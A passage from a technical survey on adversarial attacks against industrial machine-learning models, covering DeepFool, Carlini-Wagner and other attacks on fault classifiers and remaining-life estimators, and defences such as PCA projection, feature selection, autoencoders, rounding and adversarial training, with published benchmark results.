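FGSM and PGD search for an error within a fixed perturbation budget. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest change that causes an error, and the size of that change shows how close each sample is to a wrong answer.

DeepFool treats the model as if it were linear near the current input. Let D(x) be the score of the nearest wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so that D is negative while the model is right. If every input value moves by the same amount s in the most harmful direction, the linear approximation reaches the boundary when

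s = |D(x)| / Σᵢ |∂D/∂xᵢ|

In the earlier alarm example, the score of 1.1 exceeded the threshold by 0.4 and the sizes of the three weights add up to 4, so shifting each reading by 0.1 reaches the boundary. A neural network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool takes the step, recalculates D and its gradient, and repeats until the label changes. DeepFool is fast enough to run on a large test set, and the median distance it finds usefully summarizes how fragile the model is.

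The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) minimises a sum of two terms:

‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ)

The function g is positive while the model's answer is correct and zero or negative once it is wrong. The constant c sets the weight on causing an error relative to keeping the change small. C&W needs many optimisation steps per sample but often finds smaller changes than faster methods. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019) found this trade-off in models that estimate a quantity from brain signals, where an adapted C&W attack generally succeeded more often and with less distortion than iterative FGSM but took more computation.

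C&W is also a good check on FGSM and PGD when a model is extremely confident. If the model gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the loss gradient to zero, its sign is also zero, and neither method moves the input. C&W can still move it because it usually works with the class scores before the model converts them into probabilities.

JSMA, the saliency-map attack, calculates how strongly each input value affects each class score, and picks the one or two values that most raise the wrong class while lowering the others. It changes those values and repeats the process until the label changes or it reaches a limit on how many values it may change. JSMA is the most informative of these methods under a threat model where the intruder controls only a few sensors, provided the defender restricts the attack to signals the intruder can alter. ElasticNet, which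 *ReLATE+* also describes, similarly favours changing few values, by adding the sum of the absolute sizes of the changes to the quantity it minimises.

For a random forest, a defender can use a surrogate model or the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original while keeping the model's answer wrong. It uses only the model's answers but needs many queries.

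### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

Pozdnyakov and colleagues carried out most of this procedure on the simulated chemical plant. Their work is the most detailed published baseline for industrial fault diagnosis. They used an extended version of the data with 28 fault types and 100 simulation runs for each. Each run covers 2,000 time steps and goes from normal operation into the fault. They standardised the readings and cut them into the windows described earlier, each with 32 time steps from 52 sensors.

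They trained three neural networks of different designs:

| Network | How it processes a window | Parameters | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (MLP) | As a single list of 1,664 numbers | 3,452,949 | 0.89 |
| Gated recurrent unit (GRU) | One time step after another, with a memory | 204,565 | 0.91 |
| Temporal convolutional network (TCN) | With filters that slide along the time axis | 151,935 | 0.90 |

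The researchers then ran six attacks on each network at 20 values of ε, from 0.015 to 0.3. The two black-box attacks were random noise and FGSM on a surrogate MLP trained on the target's inputs and outputs. The other four were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and C&W with full access to the target. The researchers capped DeepFool and C&W at ε as well, which makes the six curves comparable but loses information about the smallest successful change. They did not test JSMA.

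The TCN's accuracy fell as follows:

| Attack | ε = 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| FGSM on a surrogate | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| FGSM | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| PGD | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| DeepFool | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| C&W | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

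At ε = 0.03, noise lowers the network's score by 7 percentage points and FGSM lowers it by 41, so most of FGSM's damage comes from the direction of the change. For the thermometer, whose readings have a standard deviation of 2 °C, this ε allows a shift of only 0.06 °C, but the attack shifts every sensor by 0.03 standard deviations at every time step.

At ε = 0.06, however, noise alone reduces accuracy to 0.55. Noise of that size adds less than half a percent to each sensor's variance. A network this sensitive might also fail after a sensor replacement or a small change in calibration, and calling the whole drop "adversarial" would hide that. The MLP withstood noise better, with an accuracy of 0.76 at the same ε.

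The surrogate attack came within three points of white-box FGSM at ε = 0.03, even though the surrogate was an MLP and the target a TCN. Keeping a model's design and parameters secret therefore gives little protection against someone who can record enough of its inputs and outputs. A plant should guard the logs of its model's outputs as carefully as the model file, and a defender who can run only one kind of test should assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Secrecy helped somewhat more at the smallest budget, ε = 0.015, where the GRU kept an accuracy of 0.71 under the surrogate attack and 0.55 under FGSM.

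The result does not measure how easily an intruder could collect the data or alter the signals. The intruder in the paper-mill example has recordings from only one controller and never sees the model's outputs, so they could not train this kind of surrogate. Like the white-box attacks, the surrogate attack changes all 1,664 values in the window.

The MLP's results fail one of the checks described above. From ε = 0.12, the surrogate attack reduced accuracy more than FGSM or PGD did with full access to the model. At ε = 0.3, accuracy was 0.31 under the surrogate attack and 0.46 under PGD, where it had hardly changed since ε = 0.06. A likely explanation is that the MLP was so confident about many windows that the loss gradients vanished and PGD could not move those windows. DeepFool, which does not use the loss, reduced accuracy to 0.24. Testing with PGD alone would therefore have overestimated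 the MLP's accuracy under attack by a factor of almost two.

The MLP's rows for DeepFool and C&W are also identical at all eleven budgets in the published table. Two different algorithms are very unlikely to match so exactly, so one row may be a copying error. The lowest accuracy across all attacks at each ε is best treated as an upper limit on the model's robustness, since a better attack could lower it further.

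### Attacks on remaining-life estimates

A model that estimates remaining life outputs a number, so accuracy no longer applies. Studies usually report the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, and attack the squared error instead of cross-entropy. If f(x) is the estimate and y the true remaining life, the gradient of the loss is

∇ₓL = 2 · (f(x) − y) · ∇ₓf(x)

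The factor f(x) − y is positive if the model already overestimates and negative if it underestimates, so an untargeted attack increases the existing error in the same direction. Some engines then appear healthier than they are, and others appear closer to failure. Overestimates are more dangerous, and to measure them a defender should leave out this factor and always push the estimate upwards.

Mode and Hoque produced an early baseline of this kind in 2020. They used turbofan data from a NASA simulator, in which 14 of the 21 sensors vary enough to be useful. On unaltered data, their best network, a GRU, predicted remaining life with an RMSE of 5.77 operating cycles. At ε = 0.3, FGSM raised the error by 194%, to about 17 cycles, and BIM raised it by 446%, to about 32. BIM examples made on a convolutional network still raised the GRU's error to 24.12 cycles. For one engine, the attacked GRU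 predicted an almost constant remaining life for more than 100 cycles while the engine wore out, which could lead a maintenance engineer to do nothing.

These percentages are relative to the clean error on only 37 engines, those with at least 150 cycles of data. The researchers chose these engines because the models are more accurate with a longer history. On the full test set, the same GRU had a higher clean RMSE of 7.62. Dividing by the smaller error makes the attack look worse in percentage terms.

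*RobustPdM* (Kundu, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to a fourth network and to PGD with random starting points. A random start helps when the estimate is almost exactly right, because the gradient above is then close to zero. One version of the attack restarted 30 times and kept the worst result. The paper reports that attacks increased the prediction error up to elevenfold.

An intruder would find it hard to calculate a new perturbation for every window in real time. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics*, Basak, Rathore and colleagues (2021) therefore looked for one perturbation that works on any window. Their algorithm goes through a set of windows one at a time. If the current perturbation fails to raise a window's estimate to more than 10% above the true value, it finds the smallest addition that does so, adds it, and clips the total to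 ε. They scaled each sensor's readings to between 0 and 1 and set ε = 0.01.

| Attacked model | Perturbation made on | Windows overestimated by more than 10% | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No attack | 28.4% | 14.7% |
| LSTM | LSTM | 86.9% | 48.3% |
| LSTM | GRU | 85.1% | 46.7% |
| GRU | No attack | 20.9% | 13.6% |
| GRU | GRU | 81.5% | 43.9% |
| GRU | LSTM | 81.3% | 44.2% |

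The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network similar to the GRU, and the perturbation transferred almost perfectly between the two. Both models already overestimated many windows without an attack, so the attack itself accounts for about 60 percentage points of the overestimation rate.

The universal perturbation only partly solves the intruder's timing problem. It adds a different amount at each of a window's 80 time steps, so overlapping windows would contain different values for the same reading. An intruder who falsifies a sensor's signal only once would need a perturbation that is constant over time, which is a stricter requirement.

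A reader also cannot directly compare the budgets in these studies with those for the chemical plant. A value of ε on a scale from 0 to 1 is a fraction of the sensor's range. Multiplying it by the range and dividing by the standard deviation converts it into standard deviations. If a sensor's range covers six standard deviations, Basak's ε of 0.01 equals 0.06 standard deviations. Basak and colleagues reused models from Mode and Hoque. If that earlier study scaled its data in the same way, its ε of 0.3 equals 1.8 standard deviations, or almost a third of the sensor's range. Mode and Hoque called their attacks stealthy, but an operator could easily notice a change of that size.

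### Measurements since 2025

All the results above date from 2024 or earlier and concern fairly small networks. They show that unprotected industrial models can fail badly, but not how today's models compare. Newer measurements are fewer, and their results are mixed.

Remaining-life models are still vulnerable. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested bidirectional LSTMs on all 10,196 windows from one set of the turbofan data and measured maintenance decisions instead of RMSE. Without the paper's proposed monitor, an attacker trying to stay hidden could trigger needless maintenance in 52.9% of cases on healthy engines. The attacker could also suppress necessary maintenance in 15.1% of cases on failing engines, an error that can destroy the engine.

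Transformers, the network design behind large language models, now also forecast sensor data. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) tests standard attacks transferred from surrogate models to four forecasting models, using data from electricity transformers (the power equipment). FGSM raised the mean squared error of iTransformer, a transformer-based forecaster, by 4.6%, from 0.398 to 0.417. The average increase across the four models was 6.1%. These increases are small compared with those on the turbofan models, but the tasks and budgets differ, and white-box attacks could do more damage.

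*CITADEL* (2026), a system that detects jamming of industrial wireless networks, held up well against white-box PGD with 100 steps and ε from 0.01 to 0.10 standard deviations. Under the strongest attack, the classifier labelled fewer than 2.2% of windows harmless. But CITADEL combines several detectors that check one another, so its results are not a baseline for an ordinary unprotected classifier.

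Researchers have also begun to test foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on time series from many fields, in work such as *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025). *Time-Series Foundation Model Embeddings for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2026) proposes using the internal representations of such models to estimate the remaining life of equipment, so their weaknesses matter for maintenance. If plants adopt this method, a weakness in one widely used model could affect many of them, and an intruder could download a public model to use as a surrogate.

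None of these newer studies repeats the Tennessee Eastman test, so they cannot show whether recent fault classifiers are more robust than the three networks from 2024. A plant that uses a newer design has to measure its own model's robustness.

### How a baseline can mislead

Overall accuracy can hide a model's failure to detect a dangerous fault. With 28 fault types in equal numbers, each makes up less than 3.6% of the windows, so an attack could make the model miss every instance of one fault while accuracy fell from 0.90 to about 0.87. Low accuracy can also overstate the danger, because the plant still gets an alarm when the model confuses one fault with another. The TCN's accuracy fell to 0.47 under PGD, but Pozdnyakov and colleagues report only accuracy, so we can't tell how many faults the network classified as normal and how many it confused with other faults.

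A defender should therefore count, at each ε, how many windows of each true class receive each label. For the most dangerous faults, a targeted attack that aims for the label "normal" is also worth running. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so it can underestimate how often an intruder could hide a particular fault.

A model can look robust merely because the test's budget is smaller than the sensor's own noise. Suppose the thermometer whose readings have a standard deviation of 2 °C is accurate only to within 0.5 °C, or 0.25 standard deviations. A model that passes a test at ε = 0.1 has withstood shifts of 0.2 °C, which are smaller than the errors it meets in normal use. An intruder could use a much larger shift without being noticed. Failing the test is serious, however, because nobody could tell the attack from ordinary measurement error by looking at that sensor alone.

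Measures of how a detector fails under attack need to count false alarms as well as missed intrusions. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker can shrink the residual to hide an intrusion or enlarge it to cause a false alarm. The paper's white-box attacks on detectors for two water testbeds reduced accuracy by more than 50% on average, while also satisfying the rule checks built into the controllers. Recall reflects only the missed intrusions, so a detector that sounds its alarm continuously has perfect recall under any attack.

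Even a small rise in the false-alarm rate can overwhelm the staff. A detector that gives one verdict a minute gives 1,440 a day. If an attack raises its false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 5%, its accuracy on normal operation falls only from 99.9% to 95%, but false alarms rise from one or two a day to 72. If a maintenance planner needs thirty minutes to check an alert, as Arunkumar and colleagues assume, those false alarms would take 36 hours of work every day.

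The correct label can also change during a test. A false reading that reaches the controller changes the process, so a window that was normal before the attack may no longer be normal. Jia and colleagues therefore recalculated the label after each change, using the operators' acceptable range for each sensor. If they had kept the old labels, they would have marked a detector wrong for correctly recognising the new danger.

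Decision thresholds need the same care. Arunkumar and colleagues treat a turbofan engine as urgent below 25 cycles of remaining life and as safe above 60. When they applied those numbers to a Porto metro compressor, whose remaining life is measured in days and capped at 14, every attack appeared to have a zero success rate. The estimates could never rise above the urgent threshold, so no attack could change the decision. Thresholds of two and seven days made it possible to detect a successful attack.

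## Reducing the dimensions of the input

The attacks on the Tennessee Eastman networks could alter all 1,664 numbers in a window. Dimensionality reduction gives the model fewer inputs. A defender can project the readings onto a few combinations of sensors, drop some of the sensors, or compress the window with an autoencoder.

Reducing the dimensions of the input should make evasion harder for two reasons. First, small shifts add up across inputs, and shifts in the directions that were removed no longer affect the output. Second, a shorter input can stop the model from relying on features that hardly vary. Such a feature can influence the output only through a large weight, which also multiplies an attacker's shift.

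Suppose a model reports a fault whenever x₁ + 10x₂ is positive. The first feature typically varies by about 2 and the second by about 0.2, so the weight of 10 gives them equal influence. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.2, the score is 2 + 2 = 4. Lowering both features by s lowers the score by 11s, so the model reports "normal" once s reaches 4/11, or about 0.36. If the defender drops x₂, the score is 2 and the attacker has to lower x₁ by 2, 5.5 times as much.

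A different fault, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0.3, has a full score of −1 + 3 = 2, so the original model detects it. Without x₂ the score is −1, and the reduced model classifies the fault as normal even when there is no attack.

The gain in this example also depends on the units. Standardisation divides each feature by its typical variation, which turns the score into 2z₁ + 2z₂ with z₁ = z₂ = 1. Both the full and the reduced model then flip at a shift of 1 standard deviation, so dropping the second feature gains nothing. On standardised plant data, the low-variance argument therefore applies mainly to sensors that move together, because a combination of them can still have a very small variance.

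### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such combinations. It works in five steps:

1. Subtract each sensor's mean, so that every sensor averages zero.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C, which holds the variance of each sensor and the covariance of each pair.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … for which C·uᵢ = λᵢ·uᵢ. The number λᵢ is the variance of the data along uᵢ.
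4. Sort the directions by variance and keep the first k.
5. Replace each input x with the k numbers z = Uₖᵀx, where the columns of Uₖ are the directions kept.

The projection keeps a fraction (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / Σᵢ λᵢ of the variance. Multiplying z by Uₖ gives x̂ = UₖUₖᵀx, an approximation of x in the original sensor coordinates without the discarded directions.

For example, the standardised water level and bottom pressure in the paper mill's tank have a correlation of 0.98. PCA replaces them with their sum divided by √2, which has a variance of 1.98, and their difference divided by √2, which has a variance of 0.02. Keeping only the sum preserves 99% of the variance.

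An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can raise one reading and lower the other, which moves the difference component by 0.14, or one standard deviation. Changing both readings in the same direction also moves the sum component by 0.14, but that is only a tenth of its standard deviation. A model that uses only the sum is therefore much harder to manipulate.

A model that receives only the sum component also can't detect a forged sensor. If the intruder holds the level reading at 0 while the pressure falls to −2, the sum component is −1.41, only one standard deviation from the mean. The difference component is 1.41, ten standard deviations from the mean. It measures the contradiction between the two readings, which could reveal the leak in the threat model.

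### Retraining on projected data

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, turned PCA into a defence. The defender chooses a projection B from the training data (for PCA, B = Uₖᵀ), projects the whole training set and trains a new classifier g on the result. Every later input goes through the same projection, so the complete model is

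f(x) = g(Bx)

The defender has to impose the projection. The first layer of a neural network can already combine its inputs in any linear way, but ordinary training optimizes for accuracy on clean data and does not favor a projection that makes attacks harder.

The paper argues for dropping low-variance components by generalising the example above. For two components to influence a linear score equally, their weights must be proportional to 1/√λᵢ, where λᵢ is the variance of component i. When the researchers trained a linear support vector machine on handwritten digits, many components with very low variance received large weights. The best attack on a linear classifier moves the input along the classifier's weight vector, so it exploits those components most. The first component had the highest variance but also the largest weight, because it separates the classes well.

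An attacker who knows the projection matrix B can compute the gradient with respect to z and multiply it by Bᵀ to get the gradient for the sensors. Bhagoji and colleagues say that known attacks still find adversarial examples against their defence, which is meant to make those examples lie further from the original input.

### What the projection achieved

The researchers used two datasets. The first has 70,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The second, which is closer to machine monitoring, has 561 features computed from smartphone accelerometer and gyroscope readings taken while 30 people walked, climbed stairs, sat, stood or lay down.

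They considered three attackers. The first knew everything, including the projection. The second had the training data and the classifier's design but did not know about the projection, so it attacked a copy without it. The third attacked a network of a different design. The table gives the share of correctly classified samples that each attack turned into errors. Perturbation sizes are ℓ2 norms, except for FGSM, and are not in standard deviations.

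| Data and model | Attack | Size | Without PCA | With PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, support vector machine, k = 80 | Optimal, full knowledge | 0.5 | 99% | 20% |
| Digits, support vector machine, k = 80 | Optimal, on a copy without PCA | 0.5 | 99% | 2% |
| Digits, neural network, k = 40 | FGSM, full knowledge | 0.11 (ℓ∞) | 92% | 49% |
| Digits, neural network, k = 40 | C&W, full knowledge | 1.0 | 65% | 30% |
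| Digits, larger network, k = 40 | Gradient step on a smaller network | 1.5 | 51% | 13% |
| Activities, support vector machine, k = 70 | Optimal, full knowledge | 0.5 | 77% | 48% |

PCA worked best against the attacker who did not know about it. But the projection depends only on the data, so an attacker who has recorded similar readings can compute one much like it.

Attacks still overcame PCA when allowed larger changes to the input. To fool the neural network on 90% of samples, C&W needed an ℓ2 change of 1.5 without PCA and 2.16 with it, an increase by a factor of 1.4. On the activity data, the change needed to reach 90% also rose by a factor of 1.4, from 0.65 to 0.93.

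According to the paper, reducing the dimensions lowers clean accuracy by 0.5 to 2% in most cases. The support vector machine's accuracy on digits fell from 91.5% to 90.6% at k = 80, a loss of 0.9 percentage points, although the paper also reports this loss as 0.22% in one place and about 1.2% in another. On the activity data, the loss was 2.3 points.

The paper also tests a softer version, called anti-whitening, which keeps every component but multiplies component i by λᵢ raised to the power c/2. This shrinks the low-variance components relative to the others. A classifier can still use them, but only with even larger weights, which training penalises. With c = 2, an attack of size 1.5 on the neural network succeeded on 34% of samples, against 39% with PCA at k = 40 and 72% with no defence. Clean accuracy was also higher than with PCA, at 97.3% against 96.7%. Plant operators worried about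 deleting a faint fault signal could try this version first.

### A comparison with better networks

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt the PCA defence and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. They trained 26 networks on the digits, keeping between 9 and 784 principal components. The network that kept the first 25 was the hardest to fool, and the attack had to change an image nearly three times as much to fool it as to fool the network that kept all 784.

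They then compared the PCA model with ordinary convolutional networks, which apply small filters to neighbouring pixels. Almost all the unprotected convolutional networks were harder to fool than the best PCA model, and one was also more accurate, at 99.5%. The PCA model couldn't use this design because projection destroys the arrangement of neighbouring pixels.

The network design might explain the whole difference, so they ran a test that kept the design fixed. They projected each image onto the leading components, mapped it back to pixels and trained a convolutional network on the result. This network was no more robust than one trained on the original images. Bhagoji and colleagues had themselves found only a marginal gain for a convolutional network.

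The two papers' measurements are compatible. PCA makes a simple, fully connected network harder to fool, but choosing a better network may help more. A defender should therefore compare the PCA model with both the same model without PCA and the best unprotected model available. A convolutional network is not always the better choice for process data. On the Tennessee Eastman process, under FGSM at ε = 0.03, the fully connected MLP was more accurate than the convolutional TCN (0.54 versus 0.49).

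PCA has also been used to detect adversarial inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that adversarial digits have unusually large values in the last, low-variance components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank borders of the images, where pixels are almost always zero in real digits but typical attacks make them slightly positive. The difference disappeared on colour photographs, and even on digits an attacker could avoid detection by changing only the leading components. Plant data can contain similar artifacts, such as the signal from a standby pump that never ran during the training period. A detector that reacts to any change in that signal may perform very well in a test but fail against an attacker who leaves the signal unchanged.

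### Selecting features

PCA does not reduce the number of sensors that an attacker can use, because each component usually mixes all of them. Feature selection does, by removing some inputs altogether. Filter methods rank features before training, for example by how much each one reveals about the label. Wrapper methods train the model on different subsets and compare the results. Embedded methods select features during training itself. The best-known embedded method, Lasso, chooses the weights w that minimise

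training loss + β · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The penalty drives the weights of less useful features to zero, and a larger β leaves fewer features.

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether feature selection helps. In *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) tested Lasso on logistic regression with three datasets: handwritten sevens and nines, ransomware, and malicious PDF files. For each model, they searched for the smallest change to the input that caused an error. Cutting the digit model from 784 features to 10 made this change about ten times larger, as measured by the ℓ∞ norm (the largest change to any single feature).

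By contrast, the total change measured by the ℓ2 norm stayed about the same as the researchers removed features, but was smaller for the model with 10. They argue that this comparison is unfair because a model with fewer inputs leaves less room for change, so they divide the ℓ2 norm by the square root of the number of features. After this correction, the 10-feature model appears seven times as robust.

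In two earlier studies that Bao and colleagues discuss, Biggio et al. and Zhang et al. concluded that feature selection makes evasion easier. Both groups counted the features the attacker had to modify, without dividing by the number available.

The right measure depends on what limits the attacker. Suppose an alarm sounds when the average of ten temperature sensors exceeds 80 °C, and all ten read 85 °C. An attacker who can shift every reading slightly must lower each by 5 °C, whether the defender uses all ten sensors or only two. An attacker who can lower individual readings by up to 20 °C must alter three of the ten to remove the required total of 50 °C. With two sensors, the total is only 10 °C, so altering one is enough.

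An intruder who has broken into a single controller resembles the second attacker. For a plant facing this threat, the number of sensors the attacker must control is more relevant than a distance divided by the number of features. Lasso tends to discard redundant sensors, which can weaken the model against such an attacker. The one-variable attack described earlier is the extreme case. Zhang and others proposed choosing features by both accuracy and the average number of changes needed for evasion, which is better suited to defending against this kind of attacker.

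Bao and colleagues also report how feature selection affects accuracy and a security score, which averages the corrected distances for three norms. On the digits, keeping 100 features roughly doubled the score and lowered accuracy by about 1.5%, while keeping 10 multiplied the score by five and lowered accuracy by about 4.5%. On the ransomware data, keeping 10 of 232 features multiplied the score by about 3.5 and lowered accuracy by about 6%. These results are for linear classifiers, and the score relies on the disputed correction.

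They also argue that selection makes adversarial examples easier to detect. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that measures how much two sets of samples differ, and found that the gap between altered and clean samples widened as they removed features. But the statistic compares whole sets, and an operator has to judge one window at a time. Carlini and Wagner found that a test based on the same statistic could not distinguish even 100 adversarial images from clean ones when a stronger attack had produced them.

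A detector that only needs to stop attacks from passing as normal can use one-sided feature selection. Bao and colleagues suggest removing only the features that indicate harmless behaviour, so that an intruder cannot outweigh suspicious signals by adding harmless-looking ones. The detector will probably raise more false alarms as a result.

### PCA as a detector in water plants

In a classifier, PCA throws away the low-variance directions. An anomaly detector can do the reverse and raise the alarm when something happens in them. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, built such a detector. It projects the current readings onto half as many components as there are sensors and actuator signals, maps the result back, and compares it with what the plant reported:

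r = |x − UₖUₖᵀx|

The alarm sounds if the residual r of any signal, divided by a value typical for that signal, stays above a threshold for long enough. A second version, windowed PCA, applies the same steps to several consecutive readings at once, so it can also detect unusual changes over time.

The researchers compared PCA with two small neural networks, an autoencoder and a convolutional network that forecasts the next readings. The table gives the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct). A perfect detector scores 1.

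| Detector | SWaT | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on single readings | 0.817 | 0.875 | 0.653 |
| Windowed PCA | 0.879 | No gain | 0.683 |
| Autoencoder | 0.844 | 0.919 | 0.750 |
| Convolutional network | 0.871 | 0.833 | 0.714 |

PCA performed nearly as well as the neural networks and beat both on SWaT. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that many relations between sensors in that plant are linear. They advise trying PCA first, as a baseline. Using windows of readings did not help on every dataset. On BATADAL, where readings are an hour apart, the score fell to 0.48 with windows of ten readings.

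Part of this performance came from leaving signals out. Some SWaT sensors behaved differently in the test period than in training, even without attacks, and would have caused many false alarms. The researchers measured this drift by the area between the cumulative distributions of each signal in the two periods, and removed the signals that had changed too much, including twelve from WADI. For a working plant, where future data aren't available, they suggest comparing the first and second halves of the training data. Removing a signal also lets an intruder falsify it without affecting the detector.

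Kravchik and Shabtai also tried to evade their own neural networks. They selected eighteen SWaT attacks that used false sensor readings, and they assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector. The controller and the detector received the same false values, so the attacker had to fool the detector and still cause the intended physical effect. In one attack, a false water level makes the plant drain a tank. When the detector monitored only that sensor, the researchers found readings that would drain the tank without raising an alarm. When they added one more signal, the readings their search produced no longer drained the tank. With changes limited to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, every attempt failed.

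This result weighs against the idea that fewer inputs are always safer. A second sensor gave the attacker another number to change, but also another physical relation to satisfy. The experiment used recorded data, so it couldn't test how the plant would have responded. The attacker was also weaker than the one in Erba, Taormina and colleagues' study, who could control the detector's data separately and did evade an autoencoder.

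The researchers did not run the evasion test on PCA. Projection leaves readings that already lie in the kept directions unchanged, so their residual r is exactly zero, whatever state of the plant they describe. An attacker who controls every signal could therefore forge readings that PCA would not flag. PCA can expose a forgery only when the attacker can't make all the readings fit those directions.

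### An autoencoder in front of a fault classifier

An autoencoder that compresses its input into a shorter code before reconstructing it reduces dimensions as PCA does, but can capture nonlinear relations. On the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, Pozdnyakov and colleagues added noise to the windows and trained an autoencoder to return the clean versions. The fault classifier then received the reconstruction, which is the same size as the original window, so the reduction happens only inside the autoencoder. It is meant to filter out an attacker's changes before they reach the classifier.

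The filter made the TCN less accurate even without an attack. Its accuracy on clean data fell from 0.90 to 0.75 when the researchers placed the autoencoder in front of the existing classifier, and to 0.77 when they retrained the classifier on reconstructed windows.

Reducing the input's dimensions kept accuracy fairly stable under most of the attacks. Under random noise, for example, the MLP with an autoencoder scored 0.76 at ε = 0.015 and 0.73 at ε = 0.3, while the MLP without one fell from 0.89 to 0.50. The two versions were equal at ε = 0.06, and below that the unprotected model was better. A plant that seldom faces larger disturbances would therefore lose accuracy in normal operation for protection it rarely needs.

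Pozdnyakov and colleagues used a simple autoencoder and expect better designs to lose less. They note that autoencoders may themselves be vulnerable to attack and need study, and that running a second network takes extra computing power.

### Rounding the readings

Quantisation keeps every input but rounds its value to a fixed grid. A small change disappears if the reading rounds to the same level as before. As with PCA, the defender retrains the model on the transformed data. Pozdnyakov and colleagues tested grids from 4 to 256 levels on the TCN:

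| Levels | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | No rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With 256 levels, the model lost no accuracy but was more vulnerable to attack than with 32 levels. The researchers chose 32 as a compromise. They got better results by combining quantisation with adversarial training, the subject of the next section.

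Rounding removes less of an attack than it seems to. Suppose 32 levels cover the range from −4 to 4 standard deviations, so that neighbouring levels are 0.26 apart. If an attacker raises every reading by 0.1, about 61% of the readings still round to the same level, while the other 39% move up by a full 0.26. The average shift is still 0.1, and over 1,664 inputs these shifts can add up as they did without rounding. An attacker who knows the levels can do better by changing only the readings that are close to rounding to a different level.

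The MLP's accuracy under random noise is consistent with this. At ε = 0.12, it was 0.77 with 32-level quantisation and 0.57 without protection. At ε = 0.3, it was 0.51 with quantisation and 0.50 without.

Rounding also complicates testing. Like a decision tree's output, a rounded value changes in steps, so FGSM or PGD may fail simply because they have no useful gradient to follow. Testing whether the model has become more robust requires an adaptive attack, one designed around the rounding.

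### Choosing the number of components

The common rule of keeping enough components for 95% or 99% of the variance is a poor guide to robustness. For the digits, 99% of the variance required 331 of the 784 components. With 331 components, an attacker who did not know about the projection still fooled the support vector machine on 57% of samples with a change of size 1.0, compared with 6% when only 100 components were kept.

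It is better to test a range of values for k. For each one, the defender fits the projection on the training data, retrains the model, and measures both clean accuracy and the smallest change that causes an error when the attacker has full knowledge. When Bhagoji and colleagues plotted these two quantities for the digits, the curve bent between 80 and 60 components. Keeping more hardly improved accuracy, and keeping fewer hardly improved robustness. The bend will lie elsewhere for other data. On the activity data, accuracy was still 96.6% with 200 of the 561 components, but fell to 94.6% with 90 and 91.1% with 30. The defender should choose k on separate validation recordings, so that the test recordings still give an unbiased final result.

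Overall accuracy can stay high even when the model no longer detects one of the faults, so the defender should also compare the recall for each fault before and after the reduction. Another warning sign is that the new model confuses two faults the old one could distinguish, since the difference between them probably lay in a discarded direction.

A short calculation can show the problem before any retraining. Let d be the average reading during a fault minus the average during normal operation. The share of the fault's signature that the projection removes is

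‖d − UₖUₖᵀd‖² / ‖d‖²

In the tank example, the forged level and the falling pressure give d = (0, −2). Keeping only the sum component preserves 99% of the variance but removes half of this signature, and the half that remains looks like ordinary variation. The calculation misses faults that change how much a reading fluctuates without changing its average, so it can't replace checking the recall for each fault.

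For a model meant to detect forged readings, the defender can also replay a recording with one sensor frozen while the others continue. If the full model flags the recording and the reduced one does not, the projection has removed the relation that exposed the forgery. The defender can then raise k, or keep the small classifier and add a residual detector to monitor the discarded directions.

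## Adding adversarial examples to the training data

A direct way to make a model resist adversarial examples is to train it on some, with their correct labels. Researchers use "adversarial training" for two procedures. In one-off augmentation, they make a set of adversarial examples once, add them to the training data and retrain the model. In adversarial training proper, they make new examples against the current model for every batch, the small group of samples a network processes before each update to its parameters.

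In the alarm example from the introduction, the attacker silenced the alarm by shifting the readings from T = 0.4, P = −0.1 and F = 0.2 to T = 0.25, P = 0.05 and F = 0.05. Suppose the engineers add the altered sample to the training data, labelled "alarm", and retraining produces a new rule that sounds the alarm when T + 2P + F exceeds 0.3. Both samples now score 0.4, so the model appears fixed when tested on the old example. But the attacker can instead lower all three original readings by 0.15, which reduces the score to −0.2 and keeps the alarm silent.

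If the engineers keep attacking each new rule and retraining, they push the model towards rules that no small shift can defeat. One such rule sounds the alarm when T alone exceeds 0.2. An attacker with a budget of 0.15 can lower T only to 0.25, so the alarm still sounds. However, this rule ignores pressure and flow, and it may raise false alarms when a healthy process runs warm.

### The min-max objective

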